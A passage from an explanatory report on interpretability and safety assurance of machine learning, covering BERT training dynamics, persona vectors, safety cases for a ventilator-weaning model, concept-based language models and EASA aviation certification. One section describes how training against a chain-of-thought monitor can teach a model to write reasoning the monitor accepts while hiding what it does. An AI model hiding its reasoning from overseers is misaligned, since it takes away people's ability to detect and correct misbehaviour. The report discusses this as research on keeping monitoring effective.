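Part of the delay between BERT's two onsets could therefore come from the output layer learning more slowly than the earlier layers. He and colleagues did not study BERT, and a slow output layer would not explain why suppressing syntactic attention lowered grammatical ability for the rest of training. But a developer who tests only outputs could conclude that an early checkpoint lacks information it already holds.

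This kind of tracking also works only if the model eventually acquires the ability. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how models pick up labels from examples in a prompt. The larger of two OLMo-2 models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, but it learned to retrieve the right label for a class of items much later. The smaller model never learned to retrieve the right label, and a Pythia model stayed at chance throughout, so it could not be used to study the order in which these abilities develop.

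### Persona vectors

Grammar suits these studies because linguists can say in advance what a correct answer looks like. Links to safety properties are much rarer. One of the more direct attempts is Anthropic's work from 2025 on "persona vectors", which represent character traits as directions in a language model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find such a direction from a plain description of the trait, for example a tendency to flatter. It takes the average activations h with and without the trait and subtracts one from the other:

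v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways that its developers did not intend. They can look for such a change by running the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and measuring how far the average activations moved along v:

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / |v|

Suppose v is (3, 4) and fine-tuning moves the average activations by (1, 2). The shift towards the trait is (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2. Developers can also subtract a multiple of v from the activations while the model runs, which suppresses the trait without retraining.

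Like testing for a hospital tag with TCAV, this method requires someone to name the trait first. If fine-tuning moves the activations by (4, −3) instead, the change is more than twice as large, but the shift along v is zero. A monitor for flattery could therefore miss a different fault that the model acquired. Chen and colleagues also began with a structure that other researchers had already described. For a network that reads X-rays or flies an aircraft, engineers would have to decide which internal property represents safe behaviour, then show that changes in it predict changes in the system's behaviour.

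### Training on an explanation signal

A network can get worse when developers train it to improve a useful internal measure, as they may be tempted to do. The BERT networks trained to pay more attention to grammatical neighbours had no significant advantage on BLiMP at 100,000 steps. Their loss was much higher, and their GLUE score was 59% instead of 74%. Someone who judged the networks by syntactic attention would have chosen the worst of the four kinds.

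Optimising a measure can also stop it from revealing what it is supposed to reveal. If developers penalised the beer-review network for attending to "a" and "the", the network could get the same information from neighbouring words. The attention map would look better, but the network would still rely on the articles.

The same concern applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this text for misbehaviour could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to more reasoning without written steps. It also links reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater control over what the written steps reveal. Its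 researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve, although they call both measures imperfect proxies.

Training against a monitor can add to the problem, because a model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor accepts. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) made test models' reasoning less monitorable in three ways, by training against a monitor, training models to compress their reasoning, and fine-tuning them on artificial documents. They then added a training stage, with no monitor involved, that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three cases. Training still optimises this reward, so developers who adopt it would need to check the result with tests not used in training.

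## A model for weaning patients off ventilators: explanations in a safety case

After training, testing and explaining a model, developers still have to convince a regulator or a hospital that it is safe to use. In many industries they do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards or regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one. With a written argument, a reviewer can see which claim an explanation supports and how much depends on it.

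### Claims, arguments and evidence

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. Its engineers work out how far away the car must notice a sign to stop comfortably, and how many camera frames it can safely miss. They arrive at three requirements for the network that detects signs. It must find a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of one, falsely report a sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

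A small part of the safety case might then look like this:

- Claim: the network detects stop signs reliably in fog.
- Argument: it meets its accuracy requirement at every level of fog that the car will encounter.
- Evidence: results on foggy images that the developers did not use in training.
- Assumption: fog on the car's routes is no thicker than in the tests.

In the example, accuracy falls below the requirement once the simulated fog passes 0.5 on the test's scale. The claim therefore holds only if real fog stays below that level, and a reviewer who knows the local weather can challenge that assumption. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles and a diamond under any part that still needs work.

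The example follows AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) always require evidence of performance and robustness, but they call interpretability a "soft constraint", which counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. To qualify, a heat map would have to help doctors catch wrong diagnoses, not just make them feel more comfortable.

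A team that does set such a requirement has to test whether the system meets it, and the guidance suggests asking experts to evaluate the explanations. Its example is a system for diagnosing eye disease that produces a map of the retina as a step towards its diagnosis. The team can show clinicians the map without the diagnosis and check whether they understand it. This is a better test than asking them whether the map looks reasonable once they have seen the diagnosis. But because this map is part of the system's own computation, the example offers less support for post-hoc heat maps.

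The 2025 paper keeps performance and robustness as the minimum. It mentions interpretability, along with reusability, among the wider qualities that developers want, and asks them to show that pursuing these does not compromise safety. It also applies the deployment stage to every later update of the component and calls for monitoring in use. In one AMLAS project, clinical use of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

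AMLAS mainly covers models that finish training on labelled data before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues plan to extend it to continuous assurance. Keeping a safety case current takes work even without that extension. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-braking system, the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, and retraining could make several of them outdated.

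### Predicting when a patient can breathe unaided

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, gave explanations a larger role. They wrote part of a safety case for a model that helps intensive care doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube from the patient's windpipe too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes more discomfort and increases the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the model's predictions of readiness should be timely.

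The model was a convolutional network trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. It used 25 features, including heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings, to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the breathing tube removed in the next hour. No hospital had used it on patients.

Jia and colleagues first compared six kinds of model by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who is not:

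| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, so people can read it directly. It would correctly order about 83 of 100 such pairs of patients, compared with 92 for the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues chose the more accurate model and used post-hoc methods to explain it.

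### Tracing an error to the training data

The first explanation helped the researchers decide what data to train on. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and another without them, and the networks' overall accuracy differed only slightly. They picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without those patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

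To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the loss for a test patient would change if training gave slightly more weight to one of the training patients:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the training patient, z_test is the test patient, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how sharply it curves. Suppose the network has one parameter, H is 2, and the gradients are 3 for the test patient and −4 for the training patient. The influence is −3 × (−4)/2 = 6. It is positive because the gradients have opposite signs, so giving the training patient more weight makes the prediction for the test patient worse.

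Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were patients whose breathing tube had to be put back in. Among the most influential examples of this kind, more were harmful than helpful, so Jia and colleagues chose the network trained without such patients.

This is weak evidence for the decision. Whether three out of 15 is a lot depends on how common failed cases were in the training data. The researchers also examined only one disagreement, in which the network trained without those patients was right. A disagreement in which the other network was right might have made the same patients look helpful. Leaving them out could remove misleading labels, but a hospital would still have to use the model on patients like them. A separate test on such patients would show whether the chosen network recognises that they are not ready.

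The explanation did, however, change which model the team developed, when the change was easy to make. Jia and colleagues also suggest a version for teams that have no suspicions about their data. These teams can start from any wrong prediction and look for what its most harmful training examples have in common.

### Checking the features against clinical knowledge

After choosing a network, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. Their reference patient had the lowest value of every feature in the data. They averaged the attributions over the whole dataset to rank the features.

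The top five factors were the patient's level of sedation, the proportion of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, and two measures of air pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The ranking largely matched clinicians' expectations and a published checklist for weaning, which begins with whether the patient is cooperative and free of pain. In the safety case, this agreement supports the claim that the model relies on clinically valid factors.

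A match with clinical expectations makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful. The scores near zero are especially weak evidence, because Bilodeau and colleagues showed that common attribution methods can give zero to a feature that strongly affects the output. An average can also hide a feature that matters a great deal for a few patients. Changing only the recorded ethnicity or gender and rerunning the model would test the claim more directly.

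The ventilator's mode is among the top-ranked features, but clinicians choose the mode, and they may change it because they already think the patient is improving. The model's prediction could then reflect their decision instead of independent evidence about the patient's condition, much as an X-ray network can rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A clinician reviewing the ranking would probably approve of the mode as a factor either way.

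### Changing the prediction for one patient

The third type of explanation was the counterfactual, an altered version of a patient's record that reverses the model's prediction. Jia and colleagues used a program called DiCE to generate three for a 78-year-old woman. A model output above 0.5 means she should stay on the ventilator.

| | Original record | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
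| Pressure kept in the lungs between breaths | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test of breathing without help | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Number of other features changed | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Model's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features had to change to reverse the prediction, which they take as a sign of robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough to establish the model's robustness in general. But the result doesn't establish robustness for this patient either, because DiCE searches for small changes without proving that it has found the smallest. Changing four features, or even one, might also have reversed the prediction.

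All three examples changed the same three features. Staff control two of them and decide when to carry out the breathing test. The other changes in the third example were slight: blood oxygen went from 98% to 96%, and the volume of each breath from 541 to 560. The three shared features may therefore account for most of the change in the model's prediction. The researchers could check this by changing only those three and running the model again, which would also help to show how far the model depends on what clinicians have already done.

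Jia and colleagues suggest that such examples could help a clinician plan what to do next, although the model does not recommend treatment. In the first example, the patient's breathing rate rises from 24 to 26 breaths a minute, but this does not mean making her breathe faster would prepare her to come off the ventilator. The example shows what would change the model's output, which may differ from what would help the patient.

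### Where explanations support the argument

The safety case divides the main claim, that the model meets its safety requirement, into claims about each stage of development:

| Claim | Evidence | Status in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | Left open |
| The choice of model weighs accuracy against readability | Comparison of six models | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training patients | Partly supported |
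| The software works as specified | None in this study | Left open |
| The model performs well | AUC | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The model uses clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT, published evidence and clinicians' opinions | Supported |

Explanations contribute to three of the seven claims. Jia and colleagues see no role for them in showing that the software works as specified, which requires ordinary practices such as code analysis and repeatable tests. They conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety on their own, and that a real deployment would often need clinical trials.

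Explanations aside, the argument doesn't show that the model performs well enough. Its evidence is that the model beat five others, but the best of six models may still not be good enough. AUC also doesn't show how many patients would have the breathing tube removed too early at the threshold a hospital used, or how many hours too early. The stop-sign example is stronger here because its engineers worked out from the danger how accurate the network had to be before they tested it.

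The same small group of researchers produced much of this work. Jia and Habli helped write the AMLAS guidance, the ventilator study and the earlier paper by McDermid and colleagues on who needs explanations. Their safety case usefully shows where explanations could fit, but no regulator has tested whether it is convincing.

### Developers, clinicians and investigators

McDermid and colleagues distinguish explanations by whether people need them before, during or after a prediction. Regulators need to understand the model as a whole before they approve it. A clinician at the bedside needs an immediate explanation of one prediction to decide whether to act on it. Accident investigators need to reconstruct a prediction that contributed to harm, and lawyers may use the same explanation to establish who is liable.

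Only developers routinely need to explain a model that is still in training. They can compare checkpoints, trace errors to training patients and change the data, as Jia and colleagues did. A regulator may review explanations of a candidate version, but its approval must apply to the version hospitals will use. A bedside explanation must come from the same version as the prediction. Jia and colleagues, like Ozechi, advise regenerating explanations after every update.

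Investigators may need to explain a version of the model that is no longer in use. If a hospital updates the ventilator model in March and investigates a death from February, explaining the March version could point to the wrong cause. The hospital would need to have kept the February checkpoint, the patient's inputs and the settings of the explanation method. If the model learned continuously, the hospital would need a way to recover the parameters the model had when it made the prediction.

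### In defence of approximate explanations

The ventilator study used explanations for two purposes that need different standards of evidence. Influence functions gave reason to suspect a problem in the training data, and DeepLIFT reassured clinicians about the finished model. The best argument for post-hoc methods applies to the first purpose, finding possible problems.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an explanation can be useful without being completely accurate. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models they know are partly false. Under Oh's principle of "bounded factivity", explanations should be true within stated limits. Under a second principle, "mediated understanding", knowledge comes from combining an explanation with expert knowledge and tests, rather than from the explanation alone.

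Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to recognise the disease and used attribution to find which parts of the tissue mattered. For the best network, attribution highlighted nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, but not the beta cells that most research on the disease emphasises. Attribution also highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to these clusters in people with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index.

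The attributions could have been quite inaccurate without undermining this finding, because the evidence came from measuring tissue. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues noticed the letters on chest X-rays in heat maps, then swapped the letters to test whether the model relied on them. If an explanation used in this way is misleading, the researchers waste an experiment.

Using explanations for reassurance is riskier, because if a feature ranking looks sensible and nobody investigates further, any error in the explanation enters the safety case unchecked. Failed searches for unknown shortcuts show that a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Oh's requirement for validation would rule out this use too, unless engineers also tested the model directly. However, Oh limits the argument to scientific discovery, relies mainly on one case study and gives no measurable standard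 for how accurate an explanation must be.

### The case for models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design. Jia and colleagues report her as arguing that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" in some respect. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. Any simpler explanation differs from the model somewhere, and the person relying on it usually doesn't know where.

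Oh replies that interpretable models are approximations too, because they simplify the world, so if we accept a readable model that fits the world imperfectly, we should also accept a readable explanation that fits a model imperfectly. But a post-hoc explanation adds a second approximation to the first. Doctors can check a readable model's predictions against patient outcomes, and the formula they examine is the one that made those predictions. A separate explanation could be wrong even when the model's predictions are excellent, and checking outcomes would not reveal the error.

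The main argument against Rudin's position is that patients may get less accurate predictions from a readable model. In the ventilator study, the gap between 0.827 and 0.923 is large enough to matter. Jia and colleagues would prefer an interpretable model if it performed about as well, but none of those they tried did.

Their comparison does not show that the gap is unavoidable. They list generalised additive models among the interpretable types but did not test one. Such a model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results, so it can represent a danger at both high and low blood pressure and still be readable. Two of the less readable models, the ordinary neural network and the random forest, also did worse than logistic regression, so the convolutional network's advantage cannot come simply from being hard to read.

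Jia and colleagues warn that even simple models become hard to interpret when they have too many features or very different kinds of features. A readable formula over pixels or individual words would mean little to most people, so researchers who want interpretable models for images or text usually have to give them larger concepts as inputs.

### Building concepts into a language model

Madsen and colleagues tried this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They work for Guide Labs, which built the model, so they have an interest in showing that the approach works. One of them, Julius Adebayo, led the randomisation tests and the hospital-tag experiments.

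Steerling-8B's developers first built a list of 33,732 concepts, using software to label 44 million short passages with free-form tags, group similar tags and name the groups. A smaller model then labelled the whole training collection of 1.5 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B learned to predict both missing words and the concepts in each passage.

The labels apply to passages, while the model estimates concepts for individual tokens. Training connects the two with the formula

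k_passage = 1 − Π over t of (1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the estimated probability that the concept is present at token t. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A concept therefore has to appear at only one token to match the passage's label.

Before the model scores possible words, it divides its internal activations h into three parts:

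h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts, and the second, û, comes from a much larger set of unnamed ones. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each word's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose a word scores 6, with 2.5 from the concept "intensive care", 1 from "medical equipment", 2 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Removing "intensive care" and holding the rest fixed lowers the score to exactly 3.5.

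This exactness doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û and the parts therefore add up to h whatever the concepts are. If the named concepts contributed −10 in the example and the unnamed ones 1, the residual would be 15 and the word would still score 6. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a dominant residual would make the explanation exact but uninformative. During training, they randomly switch off parts of the residual so that the model learns to rely on the concepts, and they add terms to the loss to keep the concepts meaningful.

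Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its importance gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. This avoids a common weakness of methods that delete or replace features, which often produce inputs unlike the training data.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison cannot show how much the concepts reduce accuracy, because less training would also lower the scores. For a cleaner comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that stayed fixed as scale increased, while their measures of interpretability improved.

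### What a readable model leaves open

Even in a readable model, the concepts may have the wrong names. To test the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test, people rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. The software's names averaged 3.98, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from other concepts averaged 2.08 or 2.72, depending on how the researchers chose them.

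The software's names therefore seem at least as good as human ones, but the second test covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. On passages held back from training, another language model rated the relevance of the labelling software's choices at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

A good name for a concept can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's reported effect on the output would be correct, but its name would leave out part of the information the model was using. This is the same kind of problem as a model relying on a hospital tag in an X-ray, except that here the concept's name could reassure people that nothing was wrong.

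The path from the text to the concepts is also hard to follow. The concept layer comes after the main network, so it can show that "intensive care" raised a word's score, but not how the network decided that the concept was present. Madsen and colleagues' method for finding related training passages measures similarity. They do not claim that those passages caused the output, or that people can understand the whole model.

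Madsen and colleagues point out that the model keeps the same list of concepts when it is retrained, which makes versions easier to compare than if each had its own list. But how much each concept contributes can still change. If "intensive care" and "medical equipment" nearly always appear together in the training text, one version may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second, with almost identical outputs.

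The model with two temperature sensors had the same problem, although anyone could read its two weights. A hospital that used logistic regression for weaning patients could see that retraining had moved weight from one air-pressure reading to another. It would still have to find out whether the new version was safe when the reading it now relied on more was wrong.

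## European aviation rules: evidence about training, testing and verification

For trained neural networks in aircraft software, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an alternative to conventional software certification. It relies mainly on evidence about how engineers trained, tested and installed the network, and less on explanations.

### Why conventional certification does not fit

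Under DO-178C, the main international standard for airborne software, engineers start with a requirement such as "warn the pilot if the engine is above 900°C". They divide it into more detailed requirements until each one corresponds to particular lines of code, then test the code against them. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. If no test reaches a line, either the tests are incomplete or the line does something that no requirement calls for.

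Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither check works on a neural network. Training sets the weights, and engineers cannot link an individual weight to a requirement. Coverage is uninformative because every neuron contributes to every calculation, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. In the model with two temperature sensors, a single reading uses both weights, so it would give checkpoints A and B full coverage even though they behave differently when a sensor fails.

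The program that multiplies the inputs by the weights is ordinary software, and engineers can certify it as such. But this would show only that the aircraft computes the network correctly, not that the network gives the right answers.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's proposed solution is learning assurance. In a 2021 consultation paper, quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency suggested shifting assurance work to the data, the learning process and its verification. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on sample data would perform adequately on new data in operation. Its later definition covers all the planned work needed to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component must also reach a specified level of performance and cope with new inputs and disturbances.

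That component, the "machine-learning constituent", includes both the network and the software that prepares its data. This is sensible, because a fault can start in either. For example, the image classifier that identified aeroplanes by the padding around their photographs had learned to use a feature that the preparation software added.

Suppose a company is building a network that finds the runway in camera images, one of the uses listed in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The company first has to define the conditions in which the network will work. EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the machine-learning constituent. The operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways with at least 5 km of visibility. The operational design domain needs finer detail, such as the sun's angle, the runway's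 size in pixels and the amount of dirt on the lens. The company must trace the parameters of the operational design domain back to those of the operational domain where they correspond.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA sets these objectives without specifying how to meet them. They propose tables that record the range and distribution of each parameter, and a procedure for filling them in. For a collision-avoidance system, their method produced a more detailed design domain than earlier attempts. The added detail lets reviewers check more, but it does not show that the developers have listed every condition that matters.

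The design domain then determines the data requirements. If it includes low sun, the training, validation and test sets all need enough images with low sun. The company must also set requirements for the accuracy and labelling of the data, check that the data meet them, and keep the three sets independent. Even with independent sets, the network could still learn a shortcut, such as relying on a style of runway lights that every airport in the data shares. The company would have to think of including unlit runways, or runways with different lights.

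For training, the company describes the network's architecture, chooses how to measure its performance, and records the computers and software libraries it used. If it wants to cite the training process itself as evidence, it has to qualify those tools, which means showing they are dependable enough for the purpose. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would rather rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the finished model. The records must still let an engineer trace a particular version of the model back through its training runs to the raw data.

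The company next verifies the trained model on independent data. It has to test the model under small disturbances and unusual conditions as well as on typical images. EASA also expects a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its development data. This objective is one of the hardest to meet. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year research project the agency commissioned to find practical ways of meeting such requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

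The last step concerns the version installed on the aircraft. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for smaller ones, often by storing the weights with fewer digits. If a model averages three sensors with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, rounding each weight to one decimal place makes them add up to 0.9, so the outputs are about 10% too low. EASA requires developers to document such conversions and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour. If the onboard computer later changes, developers must reassess which evidence still holds.

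Engineers call this sequence a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the model.

### Explanations for developers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and auditors need development explainability to find faults and justify the model's behaviour. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability to interpret an output and decide how to respond.

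An engineer might spend a week investigating why the runway network missed a runway at sunset. A pilot on approach has seconds, and a warning that glare has put the camera outside its design domain may help more than a map of influential pixels. EASA (2026) similarly says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

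Explainability is a firmer requirement in European aviation rules than in the AMLAS guidance on safety cases, which requires it only when a team can link it to a safety outcome. In 2022, EASA found that its certification specifications for small aeroplanes had no adequate provisions for explaining AI. It therefore issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires applicants to show they meet every applicable objective in EASA's guidance, including those on explainability.

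The guidance is less strict about how to meet them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list interpretable architectures, heat maps for vision systems, and rule extraction from networks as possible methods. When these cannot give full insight into the model, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. A heat map that highlights the runway is understandable and relevant, but to show that it is also "reliable", the company would first need to test the method with planted shortcuts.

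The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, whereas EASA's approach could allow them if other evidence makes up for what people cannot understand.

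Applicants also have to record data in operation to monitor safety and support accident investigations.

### No learning in flight

EASA does not allow safety-related networks to keep learning in service. It told Halldale that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Developers can retrain a model on the ground, but each update must go through a controlled and documented change process. Monitoring in service is meant to detect falling performance, which may be a reason to retrain.

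The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI, and will start by approving only models that stay fixed after deployment. The draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) likewise limits its first issue to non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International is writing the standard for use in both Europe and the US.

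Freezing the model means that engineers can explain exactly the checkpoint that will fly, although they have to do so again after each update.

Regulators also restrict how much can depend on a network. Aviation standards assign development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and the first issue of the joint standard goes no higher than level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques. Calling the network a minor part of a larger system is not enough to get it a lower level.

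The first method of compliance that the FAA agreed to for a neural network was for a much less critical function. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was level D because pilots could ignore the advice. The company documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy existing rules.

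### Where the European rules stand

EASA's guidance on AI is further along than its regulations. EASA published a first concept paper in 2021 and a second in March 2024. It described the objectives in the second paper as usable but not yet definitive guidance. These objectives covered AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2).

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the rules apply to supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

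AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. Neither proposal is therefore binding law, although EASA can already impose its objectives on individual projects through special conditions.

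The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the civil aviation regulation. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the aviation change as a technical correction.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft third concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3), in which a person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding the results of its actions. Its inclusion in the draft does not by itself permit learning in flight, because developers can train the network in a simulator and freeze it before flight.

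The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, its committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is planned for June 2027. The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, so it will not settle how to explain a network's output to a pilot.

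The FAA's more basic reservation is that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to measure properties of the deployed system, such as its expected error and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. Good training records can make a fault less likely, but they do not show how often the network fails. Testing and formal verification assess the finished network directly, without requiring anyone to understand how it works.

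### What a run of clean tests can support

Suppose a network fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high or higher would give at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that the network meets the target also depends on what the engineers believed before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so they would need about 4,700 tests to support the same claim.

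The tests must be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one landing share the same runway, weather and camera, so they are closer to one test than to 3,000. The tests must also represent the conditions of use. Engineers would learn nothing about the chance of a missed alarm after a sensor failure from temperature tests with working sensors, however many they ran.

Even perfect sampling cannot reach the failure rates that aviation demands of its most critical functions. For large passenger aircraft, regulators generally pair the effect of a failure with a maximum rate per flight hour. The table shows how many hours without failure would support each rate with 95% confidence:

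| Effect of failure | Assurance level | Maximum rate per hour | Hours needed | Continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to fly the hours in the last row. Simulators can run faster than real time, but the result would be a failure rate in the simulator, and engineers would need other evidence that the simulator was realistic enough.

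Testing cannot show that conventional software meets these failure rates either. The rates apply to a whole function, and engineers do not normally assign one to the software inside it. Instead, they rely on a strict development process, which includes tracing requirements to code. A neural network lacks that support, so it is hard to see how testing alone could justify using one at level A or B. Runtime assurance, an independent safeguard that overrides the network, could reduce how much depends on the network.

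After a network is retrained, the count of passed tests starts again from zero. Suppose checkpoint A passes 3,000 tests that include realistic sensor failures. Engineers then retrain the model to produce checkpoint B, which is equally accurate with working sensors. The 3,000 results show how A responds to a failed sensor but provide no evidence about how B would respond. An adaptive system would have the same problem after every update, since each test would involve a slightly different network.

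If the engineers saved the test inputs, they can run them again on B, which takes little effort for recorded images. But the tests become less convincing each time they influence development. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and releases one that passes all 3,000 tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all. If the versions' failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. The team would need new tests for the version it chose.

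### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers write a property as a mathematical condition, and a program tries either to prove that the network satisfies it for every input in a stated range or to find a counterexample.

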